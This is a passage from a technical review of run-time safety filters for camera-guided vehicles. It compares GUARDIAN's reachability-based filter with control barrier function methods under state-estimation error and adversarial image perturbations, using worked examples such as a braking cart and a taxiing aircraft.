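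*Estimation-Aware Reachability* uses DeepReach to train a neural network to approximate the value function. Training checks the value function's equation at random states and adjusts the network until the equation nearly holds. For the six-variable pursuit problem, training took about 1.8 hours on one graphics card. On a slice of that problem small enough to solve on a grid, the network classified between 4% and 8.5% of the unsafe states as safe. Its errors elsewhere are unknown, so a value function learned this way needs a separate check before anyone relies on it as a guarantee.

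## Filtering control inputs at run time

A reachable set computed before deployment covers every image the vehicle might receive. A safety filter runs during the drive and only has to check whether the controller's next command is safe, given the latest image. In GUARDIAN, the filter uses a value function computed in advance and an uncertainty set computed from each image.

### The filter step by step

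$V$ is the value function for the maximal safe set, so it assumes a known state and the best possible control. During the drive, each control step goes as follows.

1. The vehicle receives an image, the network estimates the state and the controller proposes a command $u$.
2. Neural network verification and the nominal error bound give the uncertainty set $\bar{\mathcal X}$, a box that contains the true state.
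3. The filter computes the lowest value the next state could have, over every state in the box and every disturbance:

$$\Phi(\bar{\mathcal X}, u) = \min_{x \in \bar{\mathcal X}} \; \min_{d} \; V\big(f(x,u,d)\big).$$

4. If $\Phi(\bar{\mathcal X}, u) \ge 0$, the vehicle executes the proposed command.
5. Otherwise, it executes the command that makes $\Phi$ as large as possible.

The standard filter does the same with the single point $\hat x$ in place of the box.

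Tracking the estimator's uncertainty makes a filter much more effective when the estimate is poor. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* tested filters on a vehicle that has to avoid a pursuer, with deliberately noisy position measurements. At the middle of three levels of initial uncertainty, 28.0% of 7,500 runs ended in a collision without a filter and 26.9% with a standard one. The standard filter acted in only 21.1% of the runs, so in at least 5.8% of them the vehicles collided without the filter ever acting. The filter that tracked the estimator's uncertainty acted in 98.8% of the runs and reduced collisions to 0.3%.

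*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes the standard filter in terms of the commands that are safe at each state. In the interior of the maximal safe set, every command is safe. On the boundary, only commands that keep the vehicle from crossing it are safe, and outside the set no command is safe. Extending this rule to an uncertain state would require a command that is safe at every state in the box. No such command exists if the box contains even one state outside the maximal safe set. In that case, Step 5 still returns the command whose worst-case outcome is least bad.

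The filter must select a single command for all the states in the box, since any of them could be the true one. But $V$ assumes that from the next step on, the control is based on the exact state. $\Phi$ therefore accounts for uncertainty in the state for only one step. This reduces computation, because $V$ needs no extra dimensions for the uncertainty. It also causes the filter's most serious weakness, which appears when different states in the box need opposite commands.

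### One step of the braking cart

The cart from the first section can brake at up to 5 m/s², and its controller updates the input every 0.1 s. The cart's estimated distance from the wall is 8 m and its estimated speed is 8 m/s, so it needs 6.4 m to stop and has 1.6 m to spare. The controller's proposed input is to coast.

Suppose the distance estimate may be off by 1.5 m and the speed estimate by 0.5 m/s. The worst state in the box is 6.5 m from the wall at 8.5 m/s, and from there the cart needs 7.2 m to stop.

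| Command | Next value at the estimate | Worst next value over the box |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0.80 m | −1.58 m |
| Brake at 2.5 m/s² | 1.21 m | −1.14 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 1.60 m | −0.73 m |

The standard filter uses the middle column and lets the cart coast. The set-based filter uses the right-hand column, where every entry is negative, and applies full braking because its entry, −0.73, is the largest.

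If the cart really is in the worst state, it hits the wall even with full braking from now on, though braking reduces the impact speed to 2.7 m/s. With the same estimation errors, the standard filter starts braking one step later, and the cart hits the wall at about 4 m/s. If the uncertainty had been this large from the start, a set-based filter would have begun braking once the estimated distance fell below about 9.6 m, early enough to stop.

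The box may also have been much smaller one step earlier. Suppose the previous estimate was 8.8 m and 8 m/s, with errors of at most 0.5 m and 0.1 m/s. The filter let the cart coast because the worst next value was 0.93 m. The true state therefore now has a value of at least 0.93 m, so it can't be one of the lost states in the new, larger box. GUARDIAN still brakes because it uses only the current image. If the filter carried the earlier box forward and intersected it with the new one, it would narrow the distance to 7.5–8.5 m and the speed to 7.9–8.1 m/s, and could let the cart coast for another step.

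### Why the box may extend beyond the safe set

Rober and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the true state in the maximal safe set even when part of the box lies outside that set. Safety here refers to the true state, although the controller has only an estimate, as in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which studies controllers with limited inputs and bounded estimation errors. The proof requires that the vehicle starts in the maximal safe set, that the box always contains the true state, and that one direction of control helps every state in the box that is at risk.

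A state is *at risk* if it is outside the maximal safe set or if some allowed command and disturbance could take it out of the set within one step. To sketch the proof, let the true state $x$ be in the maximal safe set, and suppose that steering further to the right always raises the next value of every at-risk state in the box.

1. If the executed command has $\Phi \ge 0$, the next state is in the maximal safe set, because $x$ is one of the states over which $\Phi$ takes the minimum.
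2. If $\Phi$ is negative for every command, an at-risk state must be responsible, since the next value of any other state is never negative.
3. Steering further to the right raises the next value of every at-risk state, so it also raises the lowest of these values. The filter therefore chooses full right.
4. If $x$ is at risk, full right is the best command for $x$ as well. Since $x$ is in the maximal safe set, its best command keeps it there. If $x$ is not at risk, any command does.

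The same argument applies at the next step, so the vehicle stays safe for as long as the conditions hold. The lost states in the box affect the size of $\Phi$ but not the direction the filter chooses. A negative $\Phi$ therefore means only that the filter can't rule out danger.

An implementation also has to handle ties. If an aircraft is off the runway but already heading back, its worst margin is the present one, so its value may be the same for several commands. If such a state determines $\Phi$, those commands score equally, and only the extreme command in the helpful direction is sure to be best for the true state.

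In the one-dimensional system from the second section, the state must stay between −1 and 1. Each step lasts 0.01 s, the command is at most 1 in magnitude and the disturbance at most 0.01, so the state can move by at most 0.01 × 1.01 = 0.0101 per step. Only states above 0.9899 or below −0.9899 can leave the safe interval in one step. Rober and colleagues show that the guarantee holds as long as the box doesn't extend past both of these limits. The box may cover almost the whole safe interval, and it may extend beyond one end.

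### Checks before and during the drive

A designer can check one of the third condition's two parts before deployment, because it depends only on the vehicle model and the value function. This part requires that, near the boundary of the maximal safe set, the next value changes in only one direction as the command increases. At the left edge of the runway, this means that more steering to the right always helps. In the one-dimensional system, the requirement holds for every state at least 0.02 from zero.

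The other part depends on the box, so only the vehicle can check it, and it has to do so at every step. This part holds if all the at-risk states in the current box need the same direction of control. A program can find the at-risk grid points in the box, look up which steering direction raises the value at each one, and trigger an alarm if the directions differ.

Rober and colleagues do not define what the vehicle should do when the directions differ. The formula still returns a command, but the theorem no longer covers it. For example, suppose the box allows offsets up to 7 m on either side of the runway centreline and headings up to 30° either way. An aircraft 7 m to the left and pointing 30° left can no longer stay on the runway, nor can its mirror image on the right. Steering right helps the first aircraft but harms the second. By symmetry, steering straight ahead gives the best worst-case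 outcome.

Suppose the aircraft is really 6 m to the left and pointing 30° left. Full right steering would still keep it on the runway. If the filter keeps it going straight, it moves 0.25 m further left at every step, and within half a second no command can keep it on the runway. Only very uninformative images would produce a box as wide as the one here, which is 14 m. An attacker who knows how the filter works could try to cause this failure by choosing images that make the box as wide as possible, instead of pulling the estimate towards a particular false state.

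### An obstacle in the middle

A much smaller box is enough to cause the problem when an obstacle is in the middle of the path. Suppose a vehicle of negligible width, with the speed and turning circle of the taxiing aircraft, drives straight towards an obstacle 2 m wide. Its heading is known exactly, but it may be up to 1 m to either side of the obstacle's middle.

A vehicle in the middle has to move 1 m sideways to pass the obstacle, which takes 6.8 m of forward travel at full steering. If the vehicle always passes on the left, it has to move 2 m sideways from the rightmost position, which takes 9.5 m. A filter that allows for lasting uncertainty would therefore have to commit to one side at least 9.5 m before the obstacle.

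GUARDIAN's filter doesn't do this. At a distance of 8 m, every state in the box has a positive value, since a vehicle that knew its position could still pass on one side or the other. $\Phi$ is positive too, so the filter lets the vehicle drive straight on. It first intervenes at about 7.2 m, which is too late, because a left turn can then keep the vehicle safe from only about half of its possible positions. Whatever the filter commands, the box still contains a state from which passing on either side requires moving a full metre sideways.

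The value function in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* avoids this problem because it carries the uncertainty forward. If the margin for uncertainty were 1 m, it would treat an obstacle 2 m wide as 4 m wide, so the vehicle would have to start turning by 9.5 m. This requires the much larger state space described in the previous section. Other filters also have difficulty steering around an obstacle dead ahead. In that study's simulated car test, a filter based on barrier functions had no valid command in 13% of time steps. This happened when the car was heading for the obstacle's centre and a small turn either way made no first-order difference.

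The taxiing model has a constant speed and the filter controls only the steering, so the filter cannot brake. Braking would help in most of these cases, because it gives the system more time wherever the vehicle is. A real system could stop the vehicle whenever the run-time check fails, but the designer would have to include the stopping distance in the analysis, since an aircraft pointing at the edge keeps moving towards it while it brakes.

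### The attacked taxiing aircraft

Rober and colleagues tested the filter on the simulated taxiing aircraft with a perturbation budget of 0.021 per input. Under a projected gradient descent attack, the aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with GUARDIAN when started from the same state.

Between 233 and 236 m along the runway, the box extended past the runway's edge. At 5 m/s the aircraft covers this stretch in 0.6 s, or six control steps. $\Phi$ was negative, and the filter commanded the maximum right turn of 12°. Holding this command for six steps turns the aircraft by about 7°. All the at-risk states were on the left, so the same command helped in each of them, as the theorem requires.

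Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 trajectories from different points in the first box, with random disturbances. They applied the filter's commands from the run to all of them, and every trajectory stayed on the runway. As explained earlier, these trajectories can't show whether the box contains the true state, and their random disturbances are milder than the worst case the theorem covers. The result mainly checks that the program applies the value function and the filter's rule correctly.

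The published comparison shows one attacked run without a filter and one with GUARDIAN, but none with the standard filter, so it doesn't establish whether the aircraft needed the uncertainty set or any filter would have been enough. Rober and colleagues compare the two filters with a neural state estimator only in the range-beacon experiment, where only GUARDIAN kept every trajectory inside the square.

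### Time and grid errors

Each step of the taxiing run took 0.032 s on average, about a third of the 0.1 s control interval. The stated spread, which may be a standard deviation, was 0.003 s. The beacon experiment has a state with four components instead of two, but each step took only 0.0042 s because its network is smaller. The time per step therefore depends mainly on verifying the network, not on looking up the value function.

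The lookup takes little computation because of the theorem's conditions. If the next value always rises in one direction, the filter only has to compare full left with full right when it overrides the controller. Near a single edge, the worst state is also easy to find. For the cart, it is always the corner of the box with the shortest distance and the highest speed. If the value function has a more complicated shape within the box, the filter has to search many grid points and allow for the states between them, or the minimum it finds may be too high.

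The value function also has small numerical errors, so a threshold of zero is risky. The filters in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* instead intervene when the value falls to 0.05. This buffer covers small errors near the boundary, but it does not prove that the errors are smaller than 0.05 everywhere.

The discrete-time model also assumes that a command takes effect at the moment the camera takes the image. In 0.032 s the taxiing aircraft moves 16 cm, and the cart at 8 m/s moves 26 cm. A designer can account for this movement before evaluating $\Phi$ by moving the whole box forward over the computing time, using the command the vehicle is still executing. With a network that takes several seconds to verify, this step would enlarge the box so much that the filter would override almost every command.

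### Gentler ways to intervene

Step 5 often corrects the input more than necessary. Suppose the cart's estimate is 9.5 m and 8 m/s, with the same errors of up to 1.5 m and 0.5 m/s. Coasting gives a worst value of −0.075 m, so the filter brakes at the full 5 m/s². Braking at 0.43 m/s² would be enough to keep every state in the box safe for this step.

A filter can instead choose the safe command closest to the controller's proposal, which is one of the general forms in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. This keeps the guarantee, because the first step of the proof works for any command with $\Phi \ge 0$. The filter has to use the maximizing command only if no such command exists. But choosing the closest safe command leaves a smaller safety margin. After braking at 0.43 m/s², the worst state in the box is on the boundary of the maximal safe set,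 and a slightly larger box at the next step may require full braking anyway.

Another option is to change the observation given to the controller. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies small drones that must stay apart when satellite navigation is poor. It computes the worst state consistent with the measurements and uses it either to check the policy's action or to replace the policy's observation. The perception correction of Miao and colleagues also replaces the observation, so that the car acts as if it were in the riskiest possible state.

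Replacing the observation lets the controller respond in its usual way, which may be smoother than an override. But this is safe only if the controller responds correctly to the worst state. If the controller lets the cart coast until it is 5 m from the wall, the cart will still coast when the controller receives a distance of 6.5 m, whereas a filter on the command would apply the brakes.

Any of these methods could keep the vehicle safe by stopping it at the first sign of doubt. Miao and colleagues rule this out by including in their problem definition that the corrected system should depart as little as possible from the original. They make this a soft requirement because there is no obvious way to measure the departure. GUARDIAN leaves safe commands unchanged, but how often it intervenes depends on the size of the box, and with loose verification bounds it can intervene constantly and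 still satisfy the theorem.

### More inputs and larger vehicles

The theorem applies to vehicles with one control input, such as a steering angle. A single input can only be increased or decreased, so it is clear what it means for one direction to help every at-risk state. With both steering and braking, one at-risk state may need hard braking and little steering while a neighbouring state needs the reverse. The proof doesn't cover a compromise between the two, which might save both states, one or neither.

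In the beacon experiment, Rober and colleagues can use a separate one-input filter for each of the vehicle's two inputs. Acceleration along one axis affects only the position and speed along that axis, and the square safe region limits each coordinate separately. The uncertainty set is also a box, so its worst case can be found one axis at a time. If the square contained a round obstacle, the axes could not be treated separately, because how far the vehicle could go along one would depend on its position along the other. Rober and colleagues name multidimensional inputs as future work.

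They also suggest learned value functions, which would allow more state variables than a grid. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, show how such a value function can come with a proof. They train a network to mark out a region that the vehicle never leaves under a fixed backup controller. During training, they search the whole state space for areas where this fails and train the network on examples from those areas. They call the region certified only after a complete verifier confirms the result.

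The filter predicts the next state and executes the proposed command if that state lies in the certified region. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. The filter had no safety violations when tested on a small physical racing car, on a circuit not used in training. The proof assumes that a network model of the car under its backup controller is exact throughout the region, so the test adds evidence that the filter keeps the real car safe.

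Clement and colleagues assume a known state. Combining their value function with a box of possible states would require minimizing a network's output over the box at every step, which is another verification problem to solve while driving. The backup controller is also difficult to use with a box, because it assigns a command to each state and each command is proven safe only at its own state. The vehicle would need one command that is safe for every state in the box.

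The camera evidence for GUARDIAN is still the simulated taxiing run with its 128 input values. Rober's publication list shows the paper as in review at the control journal L-CSS, and no independent replication or test on a physical vehicle is known.

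## Setting the safety margin

GUARDIAN's filter takes over when the set of possible states reaches the edge of the maximal safe set, so a larger set of possible states leaves the vehicle less of the safe region to use. A simpler rule keeps every estimate at least a fixed distance from the edge, but that distance has to cover the largest error at any state, which wastes space wherever the error is smaller.

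### What a uniform margin costs

The one-dimensional system from the second section shows the cost in numbers. Its state has to stay between −1 and 1, and its estimator is

$$\hat x = 4\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(4y) - 3, \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Rober and colleagues' measurement formula has the opposite sign from the inverse of their estimator, so the figures here use that inverse, $y = \tfrac14 \log\frac{x+3}{1-x}$. The second section corrected the estimator's sign instead, which gives the same errors.

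The estimator is about twenty times as steep at −0.95 as at 0.95. With a budget of ε = 0.1, an estimate of −0.95 means the true state is between −1.35 and −0.56, while an estimate of 0.95 means it is between 0.93 and 0.97.

A uniform margin has to cover the largest error at any safe state, which is $4\tanh\epsilon$. A state-dependent margin only requires that the whole set around the current estimate be safe. The lowest acceptable estimate is $4\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(4\epsilon) - 3$, which puts the lower end of that set at exactly −1. The estimate needs no corresponding upper limit, because the estimator never returns a value above 1.

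| Budget ε | Uniform margin | Estimates it allows | Estimates whose whole set is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.60 to 0.60 | −0.61 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | −0.21 to 0.21 | −0.24 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | none | 0.07 to 1 |

The two rules give nearly the same margin at the lower edge, because the error there is close to its maximum. Almost all of the uniform margin's excess is at the upper edge, where it keeps the system 0.40 away to guard against an error of a few hundredths. Once ε exceeds about 0.255, the margins from the two edges overlap and no estimate is acceptable.

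GUARDIAN's filter works even if some states in the set are unsafe, as long as all the at-risk states need the same direction of control. With ε = 0.3 and an estimate of −0.5, the set runs from −1.66 to 0.39. The filter commands full speed upwards, which is right for every state near or beyond the lower edge and harmless for the others. For this sensor, the condition holds for every possible reading until ε reaches about 0.74. At that value, however, the filter would keep pushing the state up until the estimate was above 0.80, so the system would be safe but confined to a narrow strip.

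Assuming more uncertainty can make a vehicle less cautious. Suppose a planner accepts any path with a collision probability below 10%, and an obstacle reaches half a metre to either side of the path. If the vehicle's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the probability of hitting the obstacle is 68%. If the planner assumes 5 m instead, it calculates a probability of only 8% and accepts the same path. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, a 2026 study of robot navigation, calls this effect probability dilution. In the study, some inflated uncertainties made the robot freeze, while others led it to violate safety constraints. Worst-case sets don't have this problem, because enlarging a set can only add states that the filter must protect.

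### Control barrier functions

The main alternative to a precomputed value function is a *control barrier function*. This is a function $h(x)$ that is at least zero on the set where the vehicle should stay, and for which some command always satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Often α(h) is a constant times $h$. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly when the vehicle is far from the edge but not at all when it is at the edge. From the commands that meet the condition, a filter picks the one closest to what the controller proposed.

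The braking cart's value function, $s - v^2/10$, can serve as its barrier function. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$ per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the cart may still coast when it has 5 m to spare, but must brake at 4 m/s² or more when it has 1 m to spare. The barrier filter therefore brakes earlier and more gently than a filter based on the value function alone, which would let the cart coast until the last possible step.

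The filter needs only $h$ and its gradient at the current state, so it works with more state variables than a grid can handle. However, Lin and colleagues say the main challenges for these methods are constructing the barrier $h$ and making sure that a permissible command exists everywhere.

For a vehicle with $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, the rate of change is

$$\dot h = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u, \qquad L_f h = \nabla h \cdot f, \quad L_g h = \nabla h \cdot g .$$

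The term $L_g h$ measures how strongly the command affects $h$. The filter can evaluate this term only at the estimated state, but the command's actual effect on $h$ depends on the term's value at the true state.

### Subtracting the largest effect of the error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, subtract the most that an error could change the condition:

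$$L_f h(\hat x) + L_g h(\hat x)u - \bar e(y)\big(\Lambda_f + \Lambda_\alpha + \Lambda_g\|u\|\big) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat x)).$$

The error bound $\bar e(y)$ is the largest possible distance between the estimate and the true state. The three constants are the steepest slopes of $L_f h$, $\alpha(h)$ and $L_g h$ anywhere in the safe set. Because $\bar e$ depends on the measurement, this condition accounts for error that varies with the state. Neural network verification could supply $\bar e$ as the distance from the estimate to the farthest corner of the box.

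Using the steepest slopes everywhere makes the condition stricter than necessary. For the one-dimensional system with $h = 1 - x^2$, $\dot x = u$ and α proportional to $h$, the condition allows the system to stand still when $1 - \hat x^2 \ge 2\bar e$. With ε = 0.1, the lowest estimate that satisfies this is about −0.47, and the true state is then no lower than −0.86. The exact set would allow an estimate as low as −0.61. The condition therefore leaves 0.14 of the safe interval unused at the bottom, but almost none at the top, because the error bound is tiny there.

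If the error is too large, no command meets the condition. One is sure to exist only if

$$\bar e(y) < \max\Big\{ \frac{\|L_g h(\hat x)\|}{\Lambda_g},\; \frac{L_f h(\hat x) + \alpha(h(\hat x))}{\Lambda_f + \Lambda_\alpha} \Big\}.$$

The first term is the distance within which $L_g h$ cannot change sign, so one direction of control helps at every possible state. The second term is large when the vehicle is safe enough without any command. In the example, the right-hand side is the larger of $|\hat x|$ and $(1-\hat x^2)/2$, which is never below 0.41. An ε of 0.1 causes errors of up to 0.40, just below this minimum. With ε = 0.2, no command meets the safety condition for any estimate between about −0.78 and 0.48. Dean and colleagues note that programmers often add a slack term so that the filter always returns a command, but the relaxed filter no longer guarantees safety.

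Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, using a model trained on 800 labelled pictures to estimate its position and pitch angle from camera images. The Segway left its safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside with the measurement-robust filter. The method therefore worked in practice, but the proof does not strictly cover this run, because the largest error was 0.201 when the filter assumed at most 0.2, and because Dean and colleagues estimated the slopes by sampling.

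### A penalty that needs no error bound

An estimation error affects the vehicle only through the command. If the controller's commands at the true and estimated states differ by at most $D$, the error lowers $\dot h$ by at most $\|L_g h\|D$. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, therefore add a penalty that grows with $\|L_g h\|$. In its simplest form, the condition is

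$$L_f h(\hat x) + L_g h(\hat x)u + \alpha(h(\hat x)) \ge \gamma_1\|L_g h(\hat x)\| + \gamma_2\|L_g h(\hat x)\|^2 .$$

The designer can choose the constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ without knowing the size of the error. If there is no limit on the command, a controller that meets this condition exists whenever an ordinary control barrier function does.

The size of the error still decides what the filter guarantees. If $D \le \gamma_1$, the vehicle stays in the original safe set. If $D$ is larger, it stays in an inflated set, where

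$$h(x) \ge \alpha^{-1}\Big(-\frac{(D-\gamma_1)^2}{4\gamma_2}\Big).$$

With $\gamma_1 = 0.5$, $\gamma_2 = 0.05$, $\alpha(h) = h$ and $D = 0.7$, the limit is $h \ge -0.2$. If $h$ is the distance to the edge of the runway in metres, the aircraft may end up to 20 cm past the edge. A designer can start from a smaller set so that the inflated set still fits on the runway, but this still requires an error bound, and the margin is again uniform.

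The constants don't depend on how the error varies. In the one-dimensional example with $h = 1-x^2$, the same values of α, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ stop the estimate at about −0.59 and 0.59. For ε = 0.1, this is about right at the lower edge but much too early at the upper one. A variant in the same study reduces the penalty as the vehicle moves away from the edge. This makes the filter less restrictive in the middle, but the penalty is still the same at equal distances from either edge.

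Larger constants are not always safer, because they make the command change faster with the estimate, so the same estimation error causes a larger $D$. They also reduce performance. When Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor that extended 1 m to either side of its centre, an ordinary barrier filter failed with errors as small as 0.1. With both constants at 2, the robot stayed safe but kept close to the middle of the corridor, even when the error was only 0.1.

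### Tuning the penalty while driving

In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues keep the form of this condition but let the penalty vary with the estimate:

$$L_f h(\hat x) + L_g h(\hat x)u + \alpha(h(\hat x)) \ge \gamma_1(\hat x)\|L_g h(\hat x)\| + \gamma_2(\hat x)^2\|L_g h(\hat x)\|^2 .$$

At every step, the program samples 100 states within the current error bound and compares the command for each with the command for the estimated state. It then searches a grid for the pair $\gamma_1, \gamma_2$ that inflates the safe set least. The penalty is close to zero where the error bound is small.

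The experiment used a tracked robot that had to pass two obstacles on a raised platform. A camera and an inertial sensor supplied the robot's position and the uncertainty in that position, and the uncertainty changed during the drive. In the experiment, the deviation period measured how long the robot strayed from its reference path.

| Penalty | Outcome | Deviation period |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the current uncertainty | safe | 16.6 s |
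| Constant | safe | 35.8 s |
| Dependent only on distance from the edge | left the safe set | 26.3 s |
| None | fell off the platform after 24 s | 26.0 s |

The third version was safe in simulation, where the error bound was constant, but on the robot its penalty did not increase when the position became less certain. The margin therefore has to vary with the error, not just from place to place.

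The adaptive filter's guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. A hundred samples can miss the state whose command differs most. The error bound on the robot was a 95% confidence region, which doesn't bound the error an attacker can cause. When the error is too large for the penalty, this filter also protects only an inflated set. Daş and colleagues let the amount of inflation vary with the state, but their proof doesn't account for how it changes as the vehicle moves. A vehicle can be 20 cm over the edge where the formula allows 20 cm, then drive to a place where it allows only 5 cm. Using the largest inflation everywhere would close this gap, but the guarantee would be looser.

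### GUARDIAN against the barrier filters

Rober and colleagues compared all three barrier methods with GUARDIAN on the one-dimensional system. The controller's target was −0.95 for the first 6 s and 0.95 for the next 9 s. A constant measurement error of ε kept the true state at the lower end of the possible range.

| Filter | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | safe; reaches the upper target and stops short of the lower one | safe; more cautious near the lower edge |
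| Measurement-robust | safe, but slower and more cautious than GUARDIAN | the optimization fails |
| Robust | safe, but equally cautious at both edges | no longer guarantees the original interval |
| Adaptive robust | less cautious, but leaves the interval at the lower edge | no longer guarantees the original interval |

The calculations above help explain the first column. The measurement-robust filter had the same state bounds as GUARDIAN, so its extra caution comes from how it uses them. The failure at ε = 0.2 also agrees with the worked example, although the exact threshold depends on the choice of $h$.

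This is narrow evidence for preferring GUARDIAN. The system has one state variable and can stop instantly, its estimator is an exact formula instead of a network, and the attack is a constant offset. Because the true state was always below the estimate, the test could reveal a safety failure only at the lower edge. At the upper edge, it shows only how conservative each filter is. The barrier methods also depend on tuning, and Rober and colleagues point out that none was designed for adversarial attacks.

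The ranking could change on a larger problem. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) criticizes set-based filters, including GUARDIAN, for becoming too conservative when it is unclear which way to steer around an obstacle, and for scaling poorly with the number of state variables. It also finds that filters based on a single estimate tend to allow collisions as the estimation error grows.

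### Staying where a safe command exists

A filter can meet its condition at every step and still bring the vehicle to a state where no command meets that condition. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) shows this for a two-dimensional system that has to stay outside an ellipse, with an uncertainty of 0.5 in each coordinate. Several simulated trajectories ended in a region with no safe command, even though the filter had chosen a safe command whenever one existed.

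The proposed remedy is a second barrier function that keeps the system where $L_g h$ has a constant sign. The same direction of control then helps at every state the system might be in, so a safe command exists however large the uncertainty is. In the example, this keeps the system on one side of the ellipse. However, the system can no longer enter the part of the safe set where the helpful direction reverses.

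This suits an obstacle in open space better than a runway. On a runway, the first barrier function pushes the vehicle away from the nearer edge, while the second would push it away from the centreline, towards that edge. The proof also assumes that commands can be arbitrarily strong. A vehicle with limited steering would have to choose a side early enough to complete the turn.

### Driving more slowly

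When the margin is too large for the space available, a designer can change the vehicle's speed, route, sensors or network. Each change reduces a different part of the margin.

A slower vehicle needs less distance to stop. In the previous section, the cart's distance error was up to 1.5 m and its speed error up to 0.5 m/s. At 8 m/s, the filter has to start braking when the estimated distance falls to about 9.6 m. At 4 m/s, it can wait until 4.0 m. Both figures include the 1.5 m distance error, which driving more slowly does not reduce.

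The taxiing aircraft benefits less from slowing down. Its turning circle depends on the steering angle, not speed, so at half the speed it still moves 3.15 m sideways while turning from a heading of 30° to parallel with the runway. If the aircraft can also brake, driving slowly helps because it needs less room to stop.

A slower vehicle also takes more images before it reaches a hazard. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) derives a robot's maximum speed from the number of measurements it needs before a possible collision. If a robot detects an obstacle 4 m away and takes 3 s per measurement, it has time for three measurements at 0.35 m/s and seven at half that speed. The extra measurements help if their errors are independent, but an attacker can corrupt all seven in the same way.

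A vehicle needs to slow down only where its uncertainty is large relative to the available space. In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026), an off-road vehicle that planned with its uncertainty slowed down for a narrow gap and drove faster elsewhere. In earlier runs without this planning, it had rolled into a ditch at the gap. A controller may also learn such behaviour. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025), a simulated driver that received information about its perception errors followed the car ahead more closely once its perception was accurate again. It completed only a third of its test drives under the conditions it had trained for, so such a controller cannot yet replace a safety filter.

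### Avoiding sensitive states

A route that avoids sensitive states lowers the largest error the margin has to cover. If the one-dimensional system stays above 0.5, the largest error for ε = 0.1 falls from 0.40 to 0.20. But the limit at 0.5 then needs its own margin. To be sure that the true state is above 0.5, the system must keep its estimate above 0.65. Avoiding the sensitive states reduces the margin from 0.40 to 0.15 but also reduces the usable range from 1.61 to 0.35.

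This trade makes sense when the sensitive region is small or the vehicle doesn't need to enter it, as with a poorly marked taxiway that has an alternative. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, build this trade into the planner. They estimate a bound on the perception error that holds with high probability near the training data, compute how far the vehicle could stray from a planned path under such errors, and choose paths that remain safe even if it strays that far. Under attack, the bound would also have to include the network's verified sensitivity and hold everywhere the vehicle could stray.

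### Adding a sensor

Another sensor helps most if it is accurate where the first one is not. Suppose the one-dimensional system gets a second sensor that mirrors the first, precise near −1 and imprecise near 1. The second sensor's set of possible states never extends below −1, and the first sensor's set never extends above 1, so their intersection always lies inside the safe interval and neither edge needs a margin for estimation error. When the true state is −0.95, both readings are clean, and ε = 0.1 for each sensor, adding the second sensor shrinks the set of possible states from [−1.35, −0.56] to [−0.97, −0.93].

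A second copy of the first sensor would not give this guarantee, because an attacker could shift both readings equally. A sensor's position also matters, as the beacon layouts in the second section showed.

The intersection is valid only if the attacker stays within the budget on both sensors. Otherwise the vehicle needs the union of the two sets, which may increase the margin.

### Retraining the network

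Retraining can reduce the network's nominal error and the sensitivity it adds beyond the scene's own. It would not help the one-dimensional system, whose estimator is already exact. Each set in that system contains exactly the states that could have produced the reading, so a smaller set would exclude a possible state, whichever estimator was used. With a camera network, a designer should first check how much of the box comes from loose verification bounds, because tightening them shrinks the box without retraining.

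Dean and colleagues give a rule for where to collect more data. They assume that the error at a state is at most

$$L r + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training states within a distance $r$, σ reflects the noise in the training labels, and $L$ limits how much the error can grow with the distance from the training states. If $Lr$ is 0.1 m and σ is 1 m, seven nearby training states keep the error below 0.5 m. Keeping it below 0.2 m takes more than 100, and no number can bring the bound below 0.1 m unless $r$ is smaller. The designer therefore needs the most data where the filter can tolerate the least error, not where the vehicle drives most often.

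Dean and colleagues present this error bound as a simplified model that holds only for certain kinds of estimator and only for unattacked images. Where distant states look alike, an accurate estimator's output must change sharply in response to small changes in the image. Extra data can therefore lower the nominal error but raise the sensitivity, which may increase the margin.
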